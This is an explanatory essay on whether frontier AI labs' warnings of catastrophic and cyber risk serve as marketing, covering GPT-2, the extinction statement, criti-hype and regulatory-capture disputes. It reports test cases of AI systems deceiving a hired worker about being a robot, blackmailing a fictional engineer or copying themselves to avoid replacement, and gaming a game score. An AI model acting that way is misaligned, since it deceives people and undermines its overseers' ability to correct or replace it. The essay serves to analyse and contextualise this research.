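# How AI companies warn of catastrophic and cyber risks, and the charge that the warnings are marketing

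## Why a company's warning about its own AI can sound like an advertisement

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They sell access to their models and also publish warnings about them. Some warnings concern cyber risk, the chance that a model helps someone break into computer systems or breaks in by itself. Others concern catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the breakdown of essential systems such as power and payments. The extreme case is extinction risk, the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans.

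People in the field sometimes estimate the probability that AI will destroy humanity, and they call this estimate p(doom). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts his between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Such estimates are personal judgements rather than experimental results, and two well-informed people can arrive at very different figures.

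### One sentence, several audiences

Suppose a lab announces that its new model can break into banks. The lab is warning of a danger, but it is also claiming that the model has a skill few human programmers have. Most product warnings don't sound like boasts, because they describe a fault that makes the product worth less, such as bad brakes in a car. But a model that can find an unknown hole in a bank's software for a thief can also find it for the bank, so the ability that makes the model dangerous is also what the lab is selling.

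People interpret the warning differently depending on who they are. A customer of the bank learns that their savings may be at risk. The bank's head of security learns of a tool that the bank should get before thieves do, and a criminal learns of the same tool. To an investor, the warning suggests that the lab is ahead of its rivals. A regulator may see it as a reason for new rules, while a more suspicious regulator may see a company trying to write those rules itself.

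In 2026, Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos from general release because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram reports that the US Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called bankers to an emergency meeting, a former White House adviser praised the company's restraint, and others dismissed the whole thing as salesmanship.

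Some warnings praise the product more than others. A lab that admits its safeguards can fail, or that it cannot tell whether a model is hiding its aims, is describing a defect that would make a bank pay less for the model. Warnings of extinction usually combine a flattering claim, that the systems will be enormously capable, with an unflattering one, that their makers may not be able to control them. Much of the disagreement over these warnings comes from listeners focusing on different claims.

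### Where the labs publish their warnings

The most technical channel is the system card, the document a lab publishes with a model to describe its tests, abilities and risks. Its natural readers are safety researchers and security specialists, and most other people learn about it through news reports. The card for Mythos ran to 243 pages. Ingram quotes a software developer who mocked the card in a video and admitted to not reading all of it. Labs also publish reports on risk alone. Anthropic has published one that evaluates how far its systems pose catastrophic risks, and it redacted one appendix.

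Launch posts are shorter and reach customers, journalists and possible recruits. Executives' essays reach a wider public and politicians. OpenAI has published one whose author calls the present "a time that calls for extreme caution" and worries that nobody is prepared for what is coming. Testimony brings the same concerns to legislators, who can act on them. A company has the least control over its staff's social media posts, which the public and the press tend to read as a view from inside.

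Securities filings are officially written for the narrowest audience. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a prospectus (Form S-1 in the United States) that lists what could go wrong for a buyer. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) says the usual risks are competition and market demand. The news site The State of AI points out that a company is legally liable for these statements, which it makes to people deciding whether to buy. That liability gives the company a reason to include a danger but much less reason to keep it in proportion, since shareholders will find it harder to sue over a risk it disclosed.

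### GPT-2, the first test case

The suspicion that AI labs issue warnings to advertise is older than ChatGPT. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a fairly obscure research lab, announced GPT-2, a language model trained on the text of 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given an opening line, it could write a page or more of coherent prose. But it often took several tries to get a good sample, and the model sometimes described fires burning under water.

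OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, but released a much smaller model, a technical paper and the code for generating text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes the decision to concern about "malicious applications" and lists four: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake social media content, and automating spam and phishing. Seven people wrote the post, including Amodei and Jack Clark, who both later co-founded Anthropic. They called the decision an experiment, said they were not sure it was right, and conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work. They hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to gain time for a discussion. The post ended with an invitation to apply for jobs.

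Many AI researchers reacted badly when OpenAI withheld GPT-2. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) recounts that OpenAI let a few news outlets try a demonstration version while researchers went without, and that some critics called this a publicity stunt. EFF, the digital-rights group, made the more careful complaint that hinting at dangers without backing them up carried risks, whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model. Others were impressed by GPT-2. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which discusses the accusation of hype, is by a former OpenAI intern who was shocked by the model's story about English-speaking unicorns, having spent part of 2016 searching an earlier system's output for a single plausible sentence.

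In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again after six months. In May, as MIT Technology Review reported, it changed course and adopted what it called a staged release, putting out larger and larger versions with time between them to look for harm. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, give the stages:

| 2019 | Parameters | Released with it |
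|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes of the model |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and a tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

During those nine months, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no evidence that anyone was doing it. These people showed little understanding of machine learning, and by mid-May there were fewer of them. Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage had prompted the discussions, so the warning had also reached would-be attackers. The report adds that monitoring forums would not detect a government or a sophisticated criminal group.

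Outside partners tested how GPT-2 could be misused. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, and this small gap made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to jihadist Islamism, though no extremist group was known to have tried this. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

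It is hard to say how much the caution contributed to that. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that by August more than five groups had told the company they had replicated GPT-2, and one group of students later published a similar model. If such models had been very useful to spammers in 2019, somebody would probably have noticed.

People who were involved have since judged the episode in different ways. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, wrote that every misuse on the list did happen, but mostly with far better systems that appeared much later, and with less effect than he had feared. The most disruptive use, low-grade text produced for money, was not on the list. He also conceded to critics that OpenAI had studied synthetic news articles but had run no experiment to support its claim about impersonation, which gave people less reason to trust the company. He suspected that withholding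 the model had provoked some people to replicate it to prove OpenAI wrong.

OpenAI's own account of GPT-2 has shifted. *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, attributes the company's handling of the model to an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in one jump, which called for "outsized caution" with the systems of the day. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had helped to decide on the release, rejected this on X. He said that no such belief lay behind the decision and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time. He feared that the company was setting up a burden of proof under which a concern counts as alarmist until somebody shows overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was blunter than the 2025 post. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", though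 one that led OpenAI to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems step by step and learning from how people use them. Clark's verdict seems better, namely that the worry was misplaced about GPT-2 itself but a fair outline of what its successors would be used for.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

GPT-2's makers had feared spam and fake news. Four years later, the heads of the leading labs warned of human extinction. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", and naming pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. The New York Times reported in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. The signatories included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis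 of Google DeepMind.

Many people with no AI model to sell also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The list of signatories begins with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the climate writer Bill McKibben and Ted Lieu, a member of Congress. The organisers said that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text would let them see how many others shared their concern.

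The May 2023 statement was only 22 words long and left out any call for a pause, so a lab could sign it and go on training its next model. An open letter that March, whose signatories included Elon Musk, had called for a halt to the development of more powerful systems. Altman had criticised that letter for lacking "technical nuance" about where a pause was needed. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) observed that the May statement hardly had more nuance, but that it did drop the pause.

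Since then, the warnings and the money at stake have grown together. In 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected organisations. In June, days after filing confidentially to go public, it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported the suggestion and noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing". In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing the labs of gambling with people's lives, and a colleague put the odds of extinction above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported the company's reply that it had always been open about "unprecedented risks". Its prospectus, published in October, included a passage on existential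 risks to humanity. In November it raised $81.3 billion, a record for a share offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### True, sincere, profitable

Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, answered that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, whether or not anybody intends it. The two were partly answering different questions, since whether a warning is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether it makes money for the speaker's company are separate matters.

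A company's warning that its model can break into banks may be true, sincere or profitable, and each of these can vary independently of the other two. The warning is true if the model can break into a real bank's systems, sincere if the executive who announces it believes it, and profitable if it brings in business from the banks. An honest executive may pass on a false claim because the engineers tested the model only on a toy network with its defences switched off, and the banks may sign up or cancel their contracts regardless. A cynical executive may invent the claim to win customers without reading the test results, which happen to support it. All eight combinations are plausible. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 seems to have been sincere but largely wrong about that model. The company had no product on sale at the time, although the attention may well have helped it find staff and funders.

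The questions still bear on one another as evidence, which may be why people treat them as one. A listener might give the bank claim a one-in-five chance before hearing the announcement. If the lab would make the announcement nine times in ten when the claim is true and one time in ten when it is false, hearing it should raise the listener's estimate to about 69%. But if the prospect of sales would lead the lab to make the same announcement six times in ten even when the claim is false, the estimate should rise only to about 27%. The profit motive makes the announcement weaker evidence without changing how dangerous the model is, so a listener who wants to know about the danger has to look at the tests.

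## The view that talk of danger sells the product

Critics who stress the profit motive argue that a lab's risk warnings promote its products, intentionally or not. This can be called the marketing objection. Many of these critics use the word "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined in a 2021 essay. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, quotes Vinsel's definition: "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype".

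Vinsel was criticizing journalists and academics, not AI labs. They accepted what boosters promised about self-driving cars, genetic engineering or AI, and then described the same changes as a menace. Vinsel likened this to taking start-ups' press releases and covering them "with hellscapes". Some of the academics had won large grants to study emerging technologies and repeated the industry's most dramatic claims in the process.

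Applying the word "criti-hype" to a frontier lab changes its meaning a little, because the lab is then both the booster and the critic. Vinsel discussed this use as a guest on the Vice podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. The word also still applies to its original target, critics who repeat the industry's hype. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, describe protesters who carry posters of killer robots and so spread the industry's picture of AI as a single, autonomous and very powerful agent.

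### Planned, accidental or sincere

The marketing objection comes in three versions, and people who make it often run them together.

The most hostile version of this view is that executives plan the warnings as publicity. Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, comes close to this in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), arguing that tales of "rogue" AI agents and predictions of disaster generate press and impress investors. The industry, according to the headline, wants to "fill its pockets". Luccioni and LaCroix similarly write that the industry's elites have "actively cultivated and weaponised" alarm about AI. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), calls the warnings "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

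A milder version is that the warnings promote the product whatever the speaker intends. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, writes that the doomsday talk of Coxon, Amodei and others is part of the sale, "intentional or not". Coxon says the warning was not a marketing stunt, but this does not refute Serazio, who never says that it was. An engineer who resigns in real horror still tells the world that their old employer is building something tremendous. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) extends the point to academics and campaigners outside the industry, who may be promoting the companies without meaning to when they talk about extinction.

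The third version is that staff sincerely believe a story that their industry rewards. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), does not doubt the good faith of Coxon or of Evan Hubinger, the colleague who put the odds of extinction above 10%. He focuses on what the belief has made possible. Fear of dangerous AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, and it still gives worried people a reason to build AI themselves. Someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software has less reason to start a lab and would probably find it harder to raise billions for one.

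Seymour also thinks the story is false. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does, and that the extinction argument mistakes a description of the model's regular behaviour for a cause. Whether the story is false is a separate question from whether the industry rewards belief in it, since an industry can reward true beliefs too.

Some people who doubt that AI will wipe out humanity do not think AI company staff are faking their concern. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses the end-of-the-world scenarios as absurd fantasies but values Coxon's thread for showing what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic think.

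Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, questions the truth of the story more than the companies' motives. Vallor told New Humanist (2024) that media and industry narratives falsely portray AI as a strange new mind that will soon surpass or threaten people. In an interview with The Herald, Vallor accepted that AI could do great harm, for instance through an error in a nuclear weapons system, but would call that a human mistake, because people had given the system that power. On this view, talk of an AI takeover distracts from the people who decide where to use AI.

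Serazio's version is the hardest to refute, but it is also the most limited claim. It could be true even if every warning the labs have issued is honest and correct.

### How danger is supposed to sell

The simplest mechanism is that warnings of danger make the product seem powerful. Serazio jokes that a technology able to end civilisation should have no trouble answering a few office emails. In *Ask Me Anything*, a study of how ChatGPT became so hyped, Bareis (2026) counts talk of apocalypse among the building blocks of the hype, in the same category as talk of a quasi-religious calling.

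The claim that warnings of extinction help sell software for writing emails is weaker than it sounds. An office manager mostly wants reliable software, and a system may be dangerous because it is unreliable. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, which suggests that companies rely a good deal on convenience in their paid advertising. Warnings of danger may appeal more to investors, who are buying a share in what the technology could become.

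Scarcity could also help sell a model. In a restricted release, a lab gives a model only to selected users because it could be misused. Those customers learn that they are important, while everyone else reads about a model they can't try. OpenAI did this on a small scale in 2019, when it showed GPT-2 to a few news outlets, and Anthropic did it on a much larger scale with Mythos. Restriction also makes a lab's claims about a model's abilities harder to check, and critics complained that Anthropic had not published how often Mythos reported software flaws that did not exist. But the lab gives up sales to everyone it excludes, so scarcity is profitable only if those people still want the model when they can buy it.

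A warning may also present the company issuing it as the only one competent to guard against the danger. Bristow and colleagues quote critics who summarize the companies' message to regulators as "you should be scared out of your mind, and only we can help you". Seymour describes the same reasoning inside the labs, where conscientious people must build the technology because worse people will build it otherwise. This reasoning is very convenient for a lab, because when someone asks why it is making a product it thinks might kill everyone, it can reply that its rivals would be worse. The reasoning could also win over recruits who would otherwise refuse the job. Bristow and colleagues add that the subject makes the work sound important and prestigious.

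Warnings of catastrophe may also help companies raise money, because a technology that will decide the fate of the species seems to deserve almost any sum, while a merely useful one has to justify its costs with revenue forecasts. Luccioni and LaCroix observe that the executives who warn of catastrophe also ask for enormous amounts of capital, subsidised energy infrastructure and looser environmental oversight, so that they can build faster than China. Bender says in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) that what companies mean by "AI" is "venture capitalists, please give us money". Critics usually infer the effect on investors from the size of the investments, which would probably have been large even without the warnings. Evidence from actual buyers and investors is needed to show that the warnings have this effect.

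The last mechanism is distraction, which could benefit a company even if the warnings sold nothing. Bender complains that the companies point to a future danger so that people won't mind the environmental destruction and exploited labour of the present. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna had already argued in Scientific American in 2023 that the labs' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) explains why the effect might be strong, arguing that a concrete possibility of human extinction "dwarfs the significance of all other problems". If someone accepts even a 1% chance that everybody dies and multiplies it by eight billion lives, a biased hiring program looks minor by comparison. Bristow and colleagues note that a company can also benefit by calling for the regulation of hypothetical systems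 while avoiding rules on the ones it already sells.

All this assumes that people can only worry so much, so a warning about extinction makes them worry less about present harms. Experiments can test that assumption.

### GPT-4 and the hired worker

Some of the critics' best examples are safety tests that became frightening stories. In autumn 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari said on American television that GPT-4, unable to solve a CAPTCHA, the visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, had asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. One of the programme's hosts called the story "terrifying".

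The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that OpenAI had given early access to GPT-4, ran the test. Its researchers wanted to know whether the model could replicate itself by getting money, renting servers and installing copies of itself on them. The center later published a transcript, *The TaskRabbit example*, which shows how much of the plan came from people.

The researchers told GPT-4 that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that it wanted to use 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. Opening an account there required solving a CAPTCHA, so the researchers also told it, "Your task is to hire a human to make a 2Captcha account for you". They gave it a TaskRabbit login, the fake name Mary Brown and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had no web browser, so a researcher clicked and typed on its instructions and described the screen to it in text.

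GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who soon set up the account. Logging in then required another CAPTCHA. The model proposed delegating it to another copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. The researcher then replaced the model's reasoning with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

After the hint, GPT-4 sent the worker a screenshot. The worker solved the puzzle, the site produced another one, and only then did the worker ask, with a laughing emoji, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse, and it came up with the excuse itself. The worker sent the second answer, and GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10% tip before going back to log in. By then the CAPTCHA had timed out, so the lie did not help it log in.

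OpenAI told the story in the system card published with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The card disclosed that the researchers had connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code and reason in steps. It also reported that the versions tested were "ineffective" at replicating themselves, and that a reliable judgement would need further experiments on the final model. But its summary of the exchange ran only a few lines, from the model messaging a worker to the worker providing the results, and left out the instruction to hire somebody, the false identity, the hint and the expired CAPTCHA.

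The headlines then dropped most of what the card had included. Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human* got the order of events wrong, since the worker had finished the original job before GPT-4 lied. But the article itself warned that some details of the experiment were unclear and reported that GPT-4 had failed at replication. Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) copied the card's steps under a headline that made the hiring sound like the model's own idea.

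Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* calls Harari's version "wildly misleading" and suggests that a company might publish such a story because it is "the best advertising money can't buy". In April 2026 the magazine corrected its own account of how the researchers had intervened.

The episode is much better evidence for Serazio's version than for planned publicity. OpenAI could have added one sentence saying that the researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a person. Without it, readers could not tell whether GPT-4 had devised the plan itself or was following instructions. The evidence that anyone planned the publicity is poor. A company that wanted to show off GPT-4's cunning probably would not have printed "ineffective" in the same section, and the Alignment Research Center wrote that the excerpt "received more attention than we anticipated".

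Even in the full transcript, the model lies without being asked to. Quanta Magazine plays this down because chatbots produce plausible text, and the internet is full of complaints about CAPTCHAs from people with poor sight. That may well explain where the excuse came from, but it still deceived the worker. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the human help in detail but still concludes that the incident "proved" a competency for social manipulation, which seems too much to conclude from one lie to one good-natured worker.

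### The blackmail tests

Headlines about Anthropic's blackmail tests also left out the set-up, which Anthropic had published. The system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, describes a test in which the model played an assistant at a fictional company. Researchers gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. They also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the replacement was more capable and shared its values.

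The same passage explained that the researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model only two choices, blackmail or acceptance. When it had other options, Claude strongly preferred gentler methods such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The BBC's headline was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", and TechCrunch's described engineers trying to take the model offline. Neither headline mentioned that the engineer, the company and the affair were invented, or that the researchers had removed the model's other options, though the articles did.

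In June Anthropic published a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which put 16 models from several developers through similar scenarios. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Anthropic wrote that it knew of no such behaviour in real use, and that the experiments had forced the models to choose between failure and harm.

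This was an odd way to advertise Claude. Anthropic ranked its own product joint worst and reported that an office assistant with access to email might blackmail staff. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo makes the related point in Quanta Magazine that a machine which really cared about its own survival would be a less useful tool, because it would sometimes refuse to work.

A critic can reply that a scheming machine sounds as if it has a mind, which is the impression Vallor objects to, and that investors might pay a great deal for such a machine. A lab that writes an extramarital affair into its test can also guess that newspapers will emphasize the affair. A test that used padded expenses instead would probably have measured much the same behaviour.

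### Two quick replies

Defenders of the labs often reply that no other industry advertises this way. In *Dear AI Companies*, an attack on the labs, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport imagines Ford publishing a slick report which warns that its pickup trucks may burst into flames and regrets that nothing can be done while "less cautious" carmakers exist. Newport's point is that this would be absurd. A defender can agree, and argue that if frightening customers were such good marketing, Ford would have tried it.

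The reply is strongest against the claim that executives plan the warnings as publicity, since few marketing departments would choose this message. It is weaker against Serazio's claim that the warnings promote the product anyway. A truck fire is of no use to any buyer, but some buyers could use an AI system that can break into banks. Arms makers also advertise how deadly their products are, but the danger they advertise is to other people. Extinction would kill the customer too, so Serazio still has to explain why warning of it would attract buyers. The reply doesn't apply to Seymour's sincere believers, because they don't issue the warnings as marketing.

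The other common reply is that scientists with nothing to sell say similar things. Hinton and Bengio had no model to promote when they signed the 2023 extinction statement. The argument that AI could cause extinction is also older than the labs. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who rejects the argument, told Quanta Magazine that it had been around for "maybe 30 years". This counts against Ball's claim in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the extinction story is "imposed by the AI industry itself". Seymour's own history also places the fear before OpenAI.

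So executives did not invent the warning, although they may still exploit it. The outside scientists' agreement also weakens Seymour's account, because the industry does not reward them and reward therefore can't be the whole explanation for the belief. It doesn't weaken Serazio's version, because outsiders can promote the companies by accident, as Bristow and colleagues argue.

A scientist with no financial interest may still depend on the labs for evidence. In July 2025 Hinton told an audience at the Royal Institution in London about a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server. Quanta Magazine compared the story with transcripts from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, and found that the researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost". When the magazine asked, Hinton said he had based the story on a paragraph in an Anthropic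 system card.

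## The view that the labs should stop frightening people

Hinton repeated the chatbot story because he thinks the public needs to hear such things. Some officials in Washington and some people in the AI industry think the public has heard too much of them. They argue that the labs use fear to get laws that suit them, or that fear does damage whatever the labs' motives.

### Sacks, Clark and the charge of regulatory capture

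Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. One way is to make the rules expensive to follow. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on safety tests and paperwork. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $20 million, which will probably close or sell itself. The big company therefore has a reason to want such a law, and legislators are more likely to pass it if they are frightened.

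Vice President JD Vance had suggested something like this, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, saying that AI companies that ask for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, made the accusation against Anthropic by name.

The occasion was *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), an essay that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had first given as a talk at a conference in Berkeley. It describes a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark writes, we turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He says he is "deeply afraid", and recalls an AI system that he and Amodei had written about in 2016. It was supposed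 to win a boat race in a video game, but it drove the boat in circles, repeatedly setting it on fire, because that scored more points. His other reasons were that Anthropic's latest model sometimes seemed aware that it was a tool, and that AI systems had begun to write some of the code for their successors.

The policy advice at the end of the essay is milder. Clark wants the labs to listen to unions and religious leaders, and the public to force companies to publish data about jobs, mental health and misbehaving models. He doesn't ask for licences or a ban. A suspicious reader could still point to his remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things".

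In a post on X, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, wrote that Sacks's frustration had been building for months. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

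### Whom Anthropic's proposals would burden

Sacks's charge holds only if the rules that Anthropic asks for burden its rivals more than they burden Anthropic. The company's main evidence against the charge is SB 53, a Californian law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, points out that the law exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He adds that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

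The exemption is a good answer. The point about customers is weaker, because it applies only to start-ups that build apps on Claude. Start-ups that train their own models are competitors, and only the exemption protects them.

SB 53 also required little new work from Anthropic. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the bill would formalise what the company already did, such as publishing system cards. That made it easy for Anthropic to support requiring the same of others. But Anthropic also said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar practices. The extra work would therefore have fallen mostly on any large developer that published less than these companies did, which is poor evidence of a plot against start-ups.

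In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a safety bill whose AI provisions OpenAI opposed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Encode and the Secure AI Project, two groups that campaign for AI safety, also backed it. Neither group has a model to sell, so their support suggests that the bill had merits beyond any trouble it might cause Anthropic's biggest rival.

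Sacks has a better case on open-weight models. Anybody can download and run them, so they compete with labs that charge for access. In July 2026 a Chinese company released one, Kimi K3, that came close to the best American models and cost less. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others then signed a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not. Quartz (2026) reports that Sacks suggested Anthropic was using safety to shield its business, and that Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban. He conceded that a ban "would protect U.S. AI companies from competition" but said this had never been his goal.

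Amodei did ask for three other things: tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to authoritarian governments, a crackdown on distillation (training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one), and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The first two would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors and do Anthropic little harm. The tests would also apply to Anthropic's own models, and Amodei would exempt the less capable models that start-ups and universities make. So part of what Anthropic wants does meet the test for capture, though the rivals it would burden are mostly Chinese companies rather than the American start-ups that Sacks had in mind.

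Sacks repeated the charge that August. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the company in a post on X, writing that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading labs and give smaller competitors an advantage. The post did not satisfy Sacks, who wrote afterwards that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American driver-licensing offices notorious for their queues. He warned that models would wait in line for approval while China's developers went ahead.

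Kahn thinks Sacks's argument is too broad, because it would also condemn kitchen inspections as regulatory capture. Almost any safety rule gives some advantage to firms that can afford a compliance department. Large chains probably find San Francisco's food safety rules easier to follow than family businesses do, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

### An interested party can still be right

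The Washington Examiner op-ed *Anthropic Armageddon* asks for "a modicum of skepticism" about Amodei's motives because he has so much money at stake. That is fair, but his financial interest doesn't make his warnings false. A company that makes smoke alarms profits from a law that requires them in every home, and the law may still save lives even if the company's lobbyists think only about sales. Scepticism about Amodei is a reason to check his warnings against other sources.

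Many AI researchers besides Hinton and Bengio take the risk of catastrophe seriously. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls regulatory capture the most popular cynical explanation for the warnings and says it is clearly false. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or higher. But a lab can still use a real danger to argue for a bad law, and the survey is not evidence that any particular bill is good.

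### What the labs stood to gain in September 2026

Sacks had accused one company, but by September 2026 Amodei and Altman were both saying that their best models were dangerous and that the law should require independent tests before release. The Associated Press asked experts, analysts and former government evaluators what the two companies had to gain, and ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) gives several possible answers. Both companies were preparing to sell shares on a nervous stock market, and looking like cautious leaders might help them raise money. Midterm elections were coming. And since the United States had few rules for AI, the companies could propose their own safety procedures before anybody else imposed stricter ones.

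Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that the industry was talking about existential risk again while neglecting existing dangers such as military AI, which is already killing people. Bender makes the same distraction argument, but Shoker has worked inside a lab.

Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training its most advanced models. Anthropic's reply is some evidence against the idea that it began calling for regulation only as the share sale approached. OpenAI's pause, unlike a speech, took time that the company could have spent getting ahead.

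The inquiry shows that the companies had motives, which nobody seriously doubted. It can't show that they acted on them, because a sincere executive with shares to sell would have made similar speeches that month. It also changes the accusation, since Sacks thinks the labs want heavy rules that small firms can't afford, whereas some of the Associated Press's experts suspect that the labs want light rules of their own design. The labs' speeches fit both theories, so seeing a law that a lab had drafted would help to decide between them.

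### The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress.

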